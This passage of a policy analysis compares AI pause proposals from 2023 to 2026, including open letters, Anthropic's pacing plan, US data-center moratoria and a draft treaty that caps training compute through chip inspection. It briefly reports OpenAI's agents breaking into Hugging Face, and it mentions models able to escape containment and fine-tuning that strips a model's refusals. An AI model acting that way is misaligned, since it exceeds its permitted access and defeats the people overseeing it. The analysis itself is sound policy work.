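The actual cost would be higher, because someone has to collect the text and the first attempts usually fail. But the compute is only 1/150,000 of what the original run used, and about 1/40,000 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At this price, a hospital could adapt the model to medical records, and someone else could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

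Open release undermines weight security more when open models trail closed ones by less. If the lag were, say, six months, protecting a closed model from theft would keep its capabilities from the rest of the world for about six months. After that, a thief could download an open model that was just as good. Distillation tends to shorten the lag, while chip controls tend to lengthen it, at least where the developers of open models depend on American chips.

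In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, compared three policies on open weights: restricting them, monitoring their risks, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* presents the case that restriction would stop criminals and hostile states from building on models they couldn't obtain, and gives models trained on biological data as an example. The government could ban publication outright, license those who receive the weights, or require a staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and watches for harm. A staged release seems the most sensible of these when a model's risks are uncertain, but its last step is irreversible, and some harms may appear only afterward.

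The first argument against restricting open-weight models is that they benefit researchers and small companies, which is why the Bureau of Industry and Security had exempted them. NTIA adds that restrictions could drive talent and investment abroad, and that some lawyers think the First Amendment protects publishing weights as it protects some software publishing. A size limit could also fail to prevent harm, because people make sexual images of children with models far smaller than those NTIA was considering.

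The strongest objection to restriction is that other countries may keep publishing. An American ban would not have stopped DeepSeek or Moonshot from releasing their models. A ban could still delay the most capable releases if American developers were well ahead, and the delay would matter more for more dangerous models. In 2024 there was little evidence about the danger. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told NTIA that it knew of no published study measuring how much specialized biological models would help someone design a weapon. Monitoring would let the government wait for better evidence, but it doesn't help once somebody has published a model that turns out to be dangerous.

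### Followers during a pause

A pause on frontier training would affect distillation slowly. Existing models would stay on sale, so followers could keep collecting their answers to train on. But there would be no newer models to copy, and the closer a follower's model gets to the one it is trained on, the less there is left to copy. Reinforcement learning might improve the follower's model further, but the follower would then need more compute and its own ideas. If the pause didn't apply to followers, their gap with the leaders would probably shrink while it lasted.

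A pause would also keep a developer from publishing models it hadn't yet trained, but it wouldn't affect weights already on other people's computers. The $330 fine-tuning job could go ahead under almost any compute limit a government might set for a pause, and it would be very hard to detect. Compute controls do somewhat more because they can limit large-scale use, as with stolen weights, but they can't stop a small group that needs only a single copy.

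A pause on training could make open release more likely. A company that can't train a better model may publish its current one to win customers from rivals or keep researchers interested. A pause that covers only training would leave that choice to the developer, so whoever drafts it would have to decide whether to restrict publication too.

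## Open letters for a pause, 2023 to 2026: what they ask for and how they would enforce it

Three open letters calling for a pause drew wide support between March 2023 and July 2026, and each made a different demand. None of them set a compute threshold, specified a penalty, or named anyone to check that training had stopped.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence | Develop tools for slowing automated AI development |
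| Trigger | None, the pause starts at once | None, the ban applies from the start | Not specified |
| Duration | At least six months | Until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Not specified |
| Signatories | 27,565 by May 2023 | More than 50,000 | 1,224 employees of AI companies at first |
| Enforcement | Companies themselves, or else a government moratorium | Not specified | An international effort with US support |

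### Six months for systems beyond GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols for outsiders to audit. Work on existing systems could continue.

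Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed, as did a few researchers at DeepMind, which would have had to pause its training. Some early names were false. According to the Future of Life Institute (2023), people had maliciously added them after someone shared the letter too soon, and the institute then improved its checks.

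The signatories already treated the three policies as separate. Alongside the pause, they listed measures for policymakers to work on "in parallel", including the tracking of "large pools of computational capability" and systems to "track model leaks". Sastry and colleagues call tracking compute "visibility". Tracking leaks is only a small part of weight security, because it may help someone find a stolen model but doesn't prevent the theft. A government could have adopted both measures without any developer pausing training.

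No major developer paused. Seven months later, President Biden's executive order introduced a reporting duty that came close to the letter's request about tracking compute. The letter may not have influenced the order, but a government could require a report more easily than a halt.

A government enforcing the pause would probably have had to use training compute as a proxy for "more powerful than GPT-4", since nobody can test a model before it exists. If, as in an earlier example, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year, they would cut it by a factor of √3, or about 1.7, over six months. By the end of the pause, a run with GPT-4's compute would then produce a model that would have needed 1.7 times as much at the start. Because researchers could keep improving their methods during the pause, it would have delayed more powerful models by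 somewhat less than six months.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, didn't sign the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because developers couldn't have done much with the extra time. The models were too weak to act as agents or deceive anyone in a significant way, so studying them for such risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good objection to pausing for research on the models, but it is weaker against the letter's other aims, since a government doesn't need a more capable model to set up a regulator or write liability rules.

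### A ban with two conditions

In its statement of October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute dropped the fixed period and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. A signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was a call for a global ban, not another temporary pause.

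The ban could last much longer than the 2023 pause, but it would stop fewer training runs. A company could train models well beyond GPT-4 as long as they fell short of superintelligence. It would be hard to tell when a company had gone too far, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. A developer could build it while sincerely expecting the new model to fall short. The statement also doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public approved.

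Its vagueness probably helped it attract support from people who would be unlikely to agree on a detailed law. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that organized an earlier statement on extinction risk, counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, as a signatory.

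Polling seemed to show similar support among the public. On October 23, 2025, a commenter on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a poll in which 64% felt that superhuman AI "should not be developed" until proven safe, and only 5% supported the status quo of "fast, unregulated development". The word "unregulated" probably lowered the 5% figure. The 64% figure is more informative, but it doesn't show how many people would still favor a ban if other countries kept developing superhuman AI, or if the ban delayed a medicine they needed.

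No government has adopted the ban. The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would put one into US law.

### A pause if everyone else pauses

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

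Several well-resourced companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes, which Anthropic left to later discussions. Anthropic said a company could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less because another company would take the lead.

Anthropic expected verification to be very difficult, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. A large cluster is easy to find, but satellite images don't show what it is computing, so some treaty drafts call for monitoring the chips. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may also violate antitrust law, a problem Lawfare discussed.

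Other critics rejected the premise. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group of internet policy researchers, disputed that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. The AI researcher Gary Marcus, who had signed the 2023 letter, argued that Anthropic's evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, not recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had said that full self-improvement hadn't yet arrived. By September, Amodei claimed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation. If he is right, Marcus's distinction still holds, but there is less time to prepare.

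### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, 2026, employees of several frontier AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The full text is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. The employees warned that their companies might be close to automating AI research and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

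By one count on the day of publication, the letter had 546 signatories at Anthropic (about 9.8% of staff), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9%). The percentages are based on employee numbers from LinkedIn. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later reported 1,324 signatures.

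Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and signed the letter, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's, according to a quotation in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. This makes sense given a forecast by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who expected full automation to produce an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. If the present interval is 120 days, one such advance every 30 days would be four times as fast as now, but at most a thirtieth of the speed Hammond forecast. A limit at that level would be pacing, whereas a pause would allow no such advances. Hammond's forecast is very speculative, and someone who doubts it has much less reason to want pacing.

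Campaigners for a halt thought the letter too weak. The campaign group PauseAI wants training to stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the employees of "softpedaling" the danger. He said experts disagreed about whether AI's chance of destroying civilization was 2–20% or at least 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed about its safety in that way. He also saw little use in the "security measures" the employees wanted time to develop, because he didn't expect any of them to hold a self-improving superintelligence. In his view, good weight security wouldn't make it safe to train such a system.

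Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a widespread view among AI developers that no company could risk slowing down alone. Suppose two companies score 2 points each if both stop and 1 point each if both continue. If only one continues, it scores 3 and the other scores 0. Each does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so both continue and score 1 point each instead of 2.

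The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving replied that the companies weren't in a prisoner's dilemma, because the danger had become too great. In the example, suppose each company that continues also does *d* points of expected harm to both of them. It gains 1 point by continuing and loses *d*, so if *d* is greater than 1, it should stop even if its rival doesn't. The dispute over whether to stop alone is therefore largely about the size of *d*. Irving added that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz wasn't yet convinced, but he said he had become much less sure after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July.

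In August Senator Sanders demanded that Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pause AI development. He reminded them that each company had promised to stop under certain conditions. Anthropic, for instance, had said in 2023 that it would pause if its ability to scale up its models outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. Sanders reasonably described the employees' request as a "pause button", but he wanted the companies to pause immediately. OpenAI restricted a new model called Astra but had no interest in an extended pause, according to thezvi.

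### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan on September 12. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, but that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he went further, calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

His plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators could publish their findings, and the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Infobae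 observed that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow the company down.

For the second step, Amodei proposed checkpoints that depend on what a model can do. According to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*, a model that could escape ordinary containment would need certification before its developer took the next step. Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust exemption so that competitors could agree on such rules. Such a checkpoint would account for better algorithms, which a fixed compute threshold doesn't. But it would apply only after a company had trained a model with the dangerous ability, so the weights would already need protection.

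OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, the most capable models would stay inside companies for longer, and stealing one would give a thief a bigger advantage.

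Working with the evaluators was the easiest step to carry out, and Anthropic had begun doing so by November. By then, a voluntary White House accord had called for similar steps across the industry, and the United States and China had set up a hotline for AI incidents, but none of these measures limited anyone's AI training.

### Why a pause needs a public decision

A pause requires someone with authority to decide that society is better off without a more capable model for now, and to defend that decision to patients who hope for new treatments, to investors, and to generals who worry about other countries. Officials who enforce chip controls don't have to make this decision, because they look at the chip's speed and who is buying it. Weight security inspectors can also do their work without judging whether the company should have trained the model.

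People who want their own country to move faster can support both compute controls and securing model weights. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI, and partly credited export controls for their lead in compute. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China meaningfully lagged only in compute. Neither argument requires an American company to train less. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei combined pacing with tighter chip controls, better protection against model theft and action against distillation. A politician could support the other three measures without supporting pacing.

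The Trump administration's position is close to that. Two days before Anthropic's June proposal, the White House issued an order that favored voluntary partnerships over mandatory approval of new models. After the September essay, Trump refused to slow down and declared that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the administration was willing to restrict access to models. In June the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to Fortune (2026). The Commerce Department's ban didn't prevent Anthropic from training the models' successors.

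Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by five researchers in Shanghai, doubted that a pause led by companies could work. The researchers pointed out that governments treat AI as a source of national power and that more and more of its development is hidden in military work. They feared that states would use calls for a pause to compete with one another. They also argued that no global pause could contain AI because thousands of start-ups and academic laboratories work on it. That would be a serious problem for a ban on all AI research, but very few of those organizations could assemble the 100,000 chips in the earlier example.

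China's state-run Global Times, as quoted by Alberto, called the September plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's plan gives that accusation some support. He wants China to agree to limits while the United States keeps restricting its chips, and he promises that pacing won't sacrifice the American lead. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask what China gets in return. The answer would have to be that an uncontrolled AI system would endanger China too, wherever it was trained.

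### Do calls for restraint protect the leaders?

Anthropic's proposals came at a convenient time for the company. According to the Fudan researchers, it had just raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and it filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1. It published its pause proposal on June 4 and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, accused the company of using fear of AI to suppress cheaper open-source rivals. Altman had earlier described Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". The industry analyst Holger Mueller wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead.

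In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to assume that Amodei is sincere. He objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

Not every kind of restraint favors the leader. A limit set at the level of the best current model stops the leader and lets everyone else catch up. In March 2023, a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI the most. Checkpoints would also stop the leader first, although its rivals would face the same delay when they reached them. A general freeze, by contrast, preserves every company's position, and expensive certification is hardest on newcomers. The design of a rule is therefore a better guide to whom it helps than its proposer's motives.

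Self-interest also can't explain all the support for restraint. Soares and Sanders want a stricter halt than any of the companies do, and the July signatories included employees of companies that were behind. Many of them may own shares that would lose value in a slowdown. Amodei's case is harder to judge. He says he opposed a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak, but his company also had much less of a lead to protect then, and the record fits either explanation.

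Critics' strongest evidence is the promise in Amodei's essay that coordinated pacing would provide more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The companies would give up little, and Anthropic did not promise in that plan to slow down alone. The obvious answer to Karpf is to let elected governments set the pace. OpenAI called for this in June, and Amodei's second and third steps depend on government support. The US government would have to take the lead, which Trump has refused to do.

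## Moratoria on data centers: stopping construction without stopping training

The open letters didn't lead any major developer to stop training, but in 2026 American states and towns stopped or delayed many data centers. Most of these construction bans aren't meant to influence how anyone develops AI, and none of them limits training. That makes them poor examples of either compute governance or a pause on AI training, even though they act on the places where companies keep their chips and their supporters call them a pause.

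| Measure | What it stops | Until | Main reasons | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas order | New connections to the main grid | The state finishes an audit | Power, water, tax breaks, neighbors | Audit nearly finished |
| National bill | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Congress passes new AI laws | AI risk, jobs, power, environment | Not passed |
| New York order | New data centers of 50 megawatts or more | July 2027 | Power, water, time to write rules | In force |
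| East Fishkill ban | Data centers in one town | June 2029 | Water, farmland, power | In force |

### The Texas order and its gaps

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas power grid, to audit every data center applying for a grid connection. No project could move forward until the audit was complete. According to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), the state wanted information on public money received, electricity and water use, on-site power, ownership, and steps to limit noise, light and traffic. The list doesn't include AI risk or what the computers will be used for, so even complete answers would not show whether a data center trains models.

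ERCOT had requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak, and about 90% came from data centers. Much of this demand was hypothetical. Thomas Gleeson, the utility commission's chairman, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, 2026). About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, according to KERA News (*Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026).

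The order had two large exemptions, according to Jacobs in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*. It didn't apply outside ERCOT's territory, for example in El Paso, or to projects that supplied their own power, since these don't need a grid connection. A developer could keep building by installing gas turbines next to its data center, which would spare the grid but increase pollution nearby.

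Abbott narrowed the second exemption on September 21, when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data center projects as well. A gas plant needs an air permit even if it never connects to the grid. But the agency kept clearing some construction permits until two advocacy groups noticed in October, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

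On November 3, Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter moratorium. Less than two weeks later, his office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts, and the agency resumed reviewing permits. The first permit it issued apparently went to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data center.

Under its terms, the pause on grid connections lasts until the audit is complete. On December 3 ERCOT still expected to finish by December 10 and present its findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). 95% of the projects had already answered, but only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier survey that carried no threat of refusal. The public will learn much less than the regulators, because only six of more than 400 projects had agreed to publish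 their individual answers. Hinojosa takes office on January 19, 2027, and says she will stop all data center approvals until the legislature passes new protections.

Construction continued throughout. Oracle told investors in September that six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus were ready, which Epoch AI converts to 618 megawatts. Epoch estimates that the last two buildings came online around November 1, when both of Abbott's pauses were in force, though Oracle hasn't confirmed this.

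### A national freeze with AI risk among its reasons

Senator Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, separately from the ban on superintelligence that he proposed with Representative Casar. The bill would impose a national moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centers, including projects already under way. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or very dense power supplies.

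The freeze would end only when Congress passed laws that expressly ended it. Those laws would have to require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share the wealth it creates, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment. These issues are contentious, so the freeze could last for many years. Even then, companies would need this approval to release an AI product, but not to train one.

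The bill's export ban is compute governance in the full sense. It would ban exports of chips for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws today, so the ban would cover Britain and Japan as well as China. The bill's reporting rules are less useful for compute governance because they would require the Secretary of Energy to publish quarterly figures on each data center's water, noise, wages and emissions, but not on its chips or training runs.

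The bill could also hinder weight security. RAND expects its highest security level to require redesigned data centers, and the bill has no exception for security work. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", so a developer that rebuilt part of a data center to protect its weights might be breaking the law.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the same bill in the House in June. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) showed both versions still in committee in late August. The idea gained support after the November elections. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium before his party lost its majority, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), and leading House Democrats did the same. But the bill the Senate passed that month, by 62 votes to 33, would only make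 data centers above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid. The House still has to consider it, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026). Like the pending chip bills, the moratorium bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, if it hasn't passed.

### New York's limit and one town's ban

Governor Hochul, who signed New York's frontier AI law, rejected a data center moratorium in May 2026 but imposed one by executive order in July. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) calls it the first statewide moratorium in the country. The moratorium lasts a year, applies to data centers that can draw at least 50 megawatts, and is meant to give the state time to write rules. New York had 30 applications pending.

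A cluster just below that limit could still do a large training run. At the power draw used in the first section, 50 megawatts can run about 39,000 H100s, not counting power for cooling and networking. Those chips would take about 74 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which New York's AI law applies. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, supports Hochul's order over a broader bill that the legislature approved in June. The group would probably have been less supportive if the order had threatened its members' training runs.

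The East Fishkill town board had passed a three-year moratorium a month before Hochul acted, after residents learned of a proposed one-gigawatt data center that could have been the largest in the state. WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026) quotes a farmer whose aquifer had already run dry in some years. In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek has paused air and water permits for new and expanding data centers until July 2027, which stops most large projects there, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

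### Which complaints money can settle

Supporters of these bans often have different reasons for them. About six in ten Americans want to limit the number of new data centers, and a majority are very concerned about electricity prices or local water supplies, according to the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate* (2026). Local officials ask how many people a data center will employ, and the estimates vary widely. Oracle's representatives have spoken of 1,000 long-term jobs in Abilene, while the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100. Sanders worries more about AI eliminating jobs everywhere else.

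His bill also cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out", and quotes the 2023 pause letter at length. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Abbott's order contains no such language.

People who support a moratorium for different reasons would be satisfied by different concessions. Hochul has suggested that developers pay communities $1 million per megawatt. For the 128-megawatt cluster in the first section, that would be $128 million, less than a fifth of the roughly $700 million that its 145-day training run would cost at $2 per chip-hour. A developer could pay that, and many residents might think the deal fair, but it would not make people who fear the finished model any safer.

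### What happens to training during a freeze

Existing clusters keep running. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data center at about 946 megawatts. If it were full of H100s drawing power at the same rate, it would hold about 740,000 of them and perform

740,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

It could finish the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 days, and in a year it could perform more than 90 times the 10²⁶-operation threshold in Biden's order. Cooling would reduce its computing capacity, while newer chips would increase it.

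A 100-megawatt data center takes about two years to build in the United States, according to *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift* (Lacalle, 2026). A state that stops approving projects today therefore mostly delays computing power that would have become available in 2028 or later. Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, likewise expects local measures to leave most existing projects alone. The national bill would affect capacity much sooner, because it would also stop work on half-finished buildings.

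Some of the delayed capacity will move. A company that can't build in New York can look for land in another state, and one that can't build anywhere in the country can install its chips abroad if export rules allow. The national bill tries to prevent the move abroad with an export ban, which a state can't impose.

Developers that run short of chips have to choose what to cut. Suppose a company has 300,000 H100s, with 180,000 serving customers and 120,000 available for training. The example run takes 121 days on the training chips. If customer demand grows during a freeze, the company could move training chips over to serve it, which would slow the next model. Or it could raise prices, limit free use and move 80,000 chips from serving customers to training, which would cut the run to 72 days. A freeze could therefore speed up a frontier training run while making existing models more expensive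 or less available to hospitals, schools and small businesses that only want to use them. The company couldn't keep this up indefinitely, because customers help pay for training, but none of the bans would prevent it from shifting chips this way.

How a moratorium fails also depends on its motive. If the aim is to stop construction, it fails when a developer breaks the ban, and neighbors will see the building go up. A moratorium meant to prevent a dangerous model could fail even if everybody obeys it, because the model could still appear on schedule.

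### Slowing the frontier by accident

A long national freeze would probably still slow frontier development. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, it grows fourfold in a year. At the eight-month halving rate given earlier, better methods also make each unit of compute about 2.8 times as effective, for a combined gain of about 11 times. If developers could add no computing power, the gain would be only about 2.8 times. They could soften the effect by training for longer or using chips that now serve customers, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit on the slowdown than a forecast.

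Critics of the moratorium partly agree that it would work. Lacalle warns that how fast a country adds computing power matters more than how much it already has, and that a freeze would let China catch up while American capacity stalls. He says local opposition blocked or delayed about $198 billion of American projects in the first half of 2026, compared with $690 to $725 billion in AI investment planned for the year. If he is right, construction bans have already restrained the industry more than the letters did. But he also gives a good reason not to use them for this purpose, since an American freeze would not limit other countries. The bill's export ban would slow China only as far as it still depends on American chips.

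A construction freeze is also poorly targeted. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call broad bans on data centers "poorly-reasoned" and worry that a political backlash will produce them. They want any intervention to target only the development work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to delay the use of existing AI as little as possible. A construction freeze would not single out that work, and it would slow the use of existing AI. They would instead set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, then press companies to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or wider use of existing models. They aren't certain that even this approach's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

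Advocates of a pause may still value the bans because they could draw voters to the cause. Data centers were on the ballot in at least 40 jurisdictions in ten states in November, and voters approved nearly every proposed restriction, according to Business Standard's *Why Democrats' win in US midterms could spell trouble*. After the results, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on AI development itself. People who have won a say over whether a company builds a data center may well then ask what the company will train there.

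That support may not last, though. Only 2% of likely voters in New York named AI data centers as their most important issue in the governor's race, and opposition to a nearby data center that uses a lot of electricity differs from the support for restricting superhuman AI in the 2025 poll. If the Senate's bill becomes law and electricity prices stop rising, many of these voters could lose interest, while the developers would have their new clusters.

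## Treaty proposals: a halt to training enforced through chips

Whereas a data center moratorium stops construction but lets developers keep training, several proposed treaties would ban training more powerful models but let most data centers keep running existing ones. Inspectors would enforce the ban by tracking chips, so the treaties would combine compute governance and a moratorium on training in a single policy. No government has adopted such a treaty.

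The fullest draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They don't think developers are on course to make superintelligence controllable before someone builds it, and they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, so their halt would last until the danger had passed, possibly for decades. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also called on the United States and China to cooperate on a pause, though only a temporary one, according to Semafor.

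These proposals start with the United States and China because a halt by only one of them wouldn't last long. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let everyone else continue, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models such agreements mathematically, finds that even a slowdown can backfire if only the leader accepts it. In one version of the model, limits on the leader made it less likely to cause a catastrophe itself but raised the overall risk of one, because the follower kept racing.

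### What the draft treaty would ban

The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP. The last column below shows how soon the 100,000-chip cluster from the first section would reach each limit:

| Training run | Rule | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | None | 4 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | 7 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | 42 minutes |

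The cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is very low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and the example run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take 500 times as much. Scher and colleagues use compute only as a proxy for what a model can do, and they set the cap below the level they consider dangerous to leave room for algorithms to improve.

Approval would also be strict. A hospital network in Brazil that wanted to use 3 × 10²² FLOP to train a model to read scans would have to show the treaty's technical body all of its code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the data center and agree in writing, and the hospital network could use only training methods on an approved list. The technical body could exempt medical models from some of these requirements, but the United States and China could each veto the exemption.

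Any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Countries would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Companies could keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger data center and use it remotely.

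Inspectors would check what registered chips were doing. They could work on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, or rerun a job to see whether the owner had described it honestly. With the algorithms of 2025, training needs far faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to inference. If the technical body still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

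The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say banning research is normally a bad idea, but without this ban, more efficient training could weaken the compute cap. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, then after five years a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP cap could match one that takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, almost half the compute of the example run. The transformer architecture behind today's language models may by itself have cut the compute required by a factor of seven.

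Governments would interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organizations that used to develop AI. This looks manageable for the leading companies, whose technical staff Scher and colleagues estimate at about 5,000. Monitoring the millions of people who know the basics would be much harder, and a ban on teaching or publishing certain mathematics would face the free-speech objections raised over open weights. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it may let one to ten people control superintelligence.

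The draft leaves penalties for banned research to each country, provided they are severe enough to deter. Its commentary suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Members wouldn't sell AI chips to countries outside the treaty, which also gives those countries a reason to join. If a government broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Putting chips in a few known places makes them easier to inspect and disable.

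### Models that already exist

Models trained before the treaty could stay in use. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and developers had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from running copies of those published models, so their proposal would limit how much further training anyone can do on them.

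Of the projects described earlier, that limit would prohibit training the Lisbon developer's model on 200 billion tokens of another model's answers, which takes 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times the limit. The $330 fine-tuning job would remain legal because it takes only 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about a fortieth of the level at which monitoring begins.

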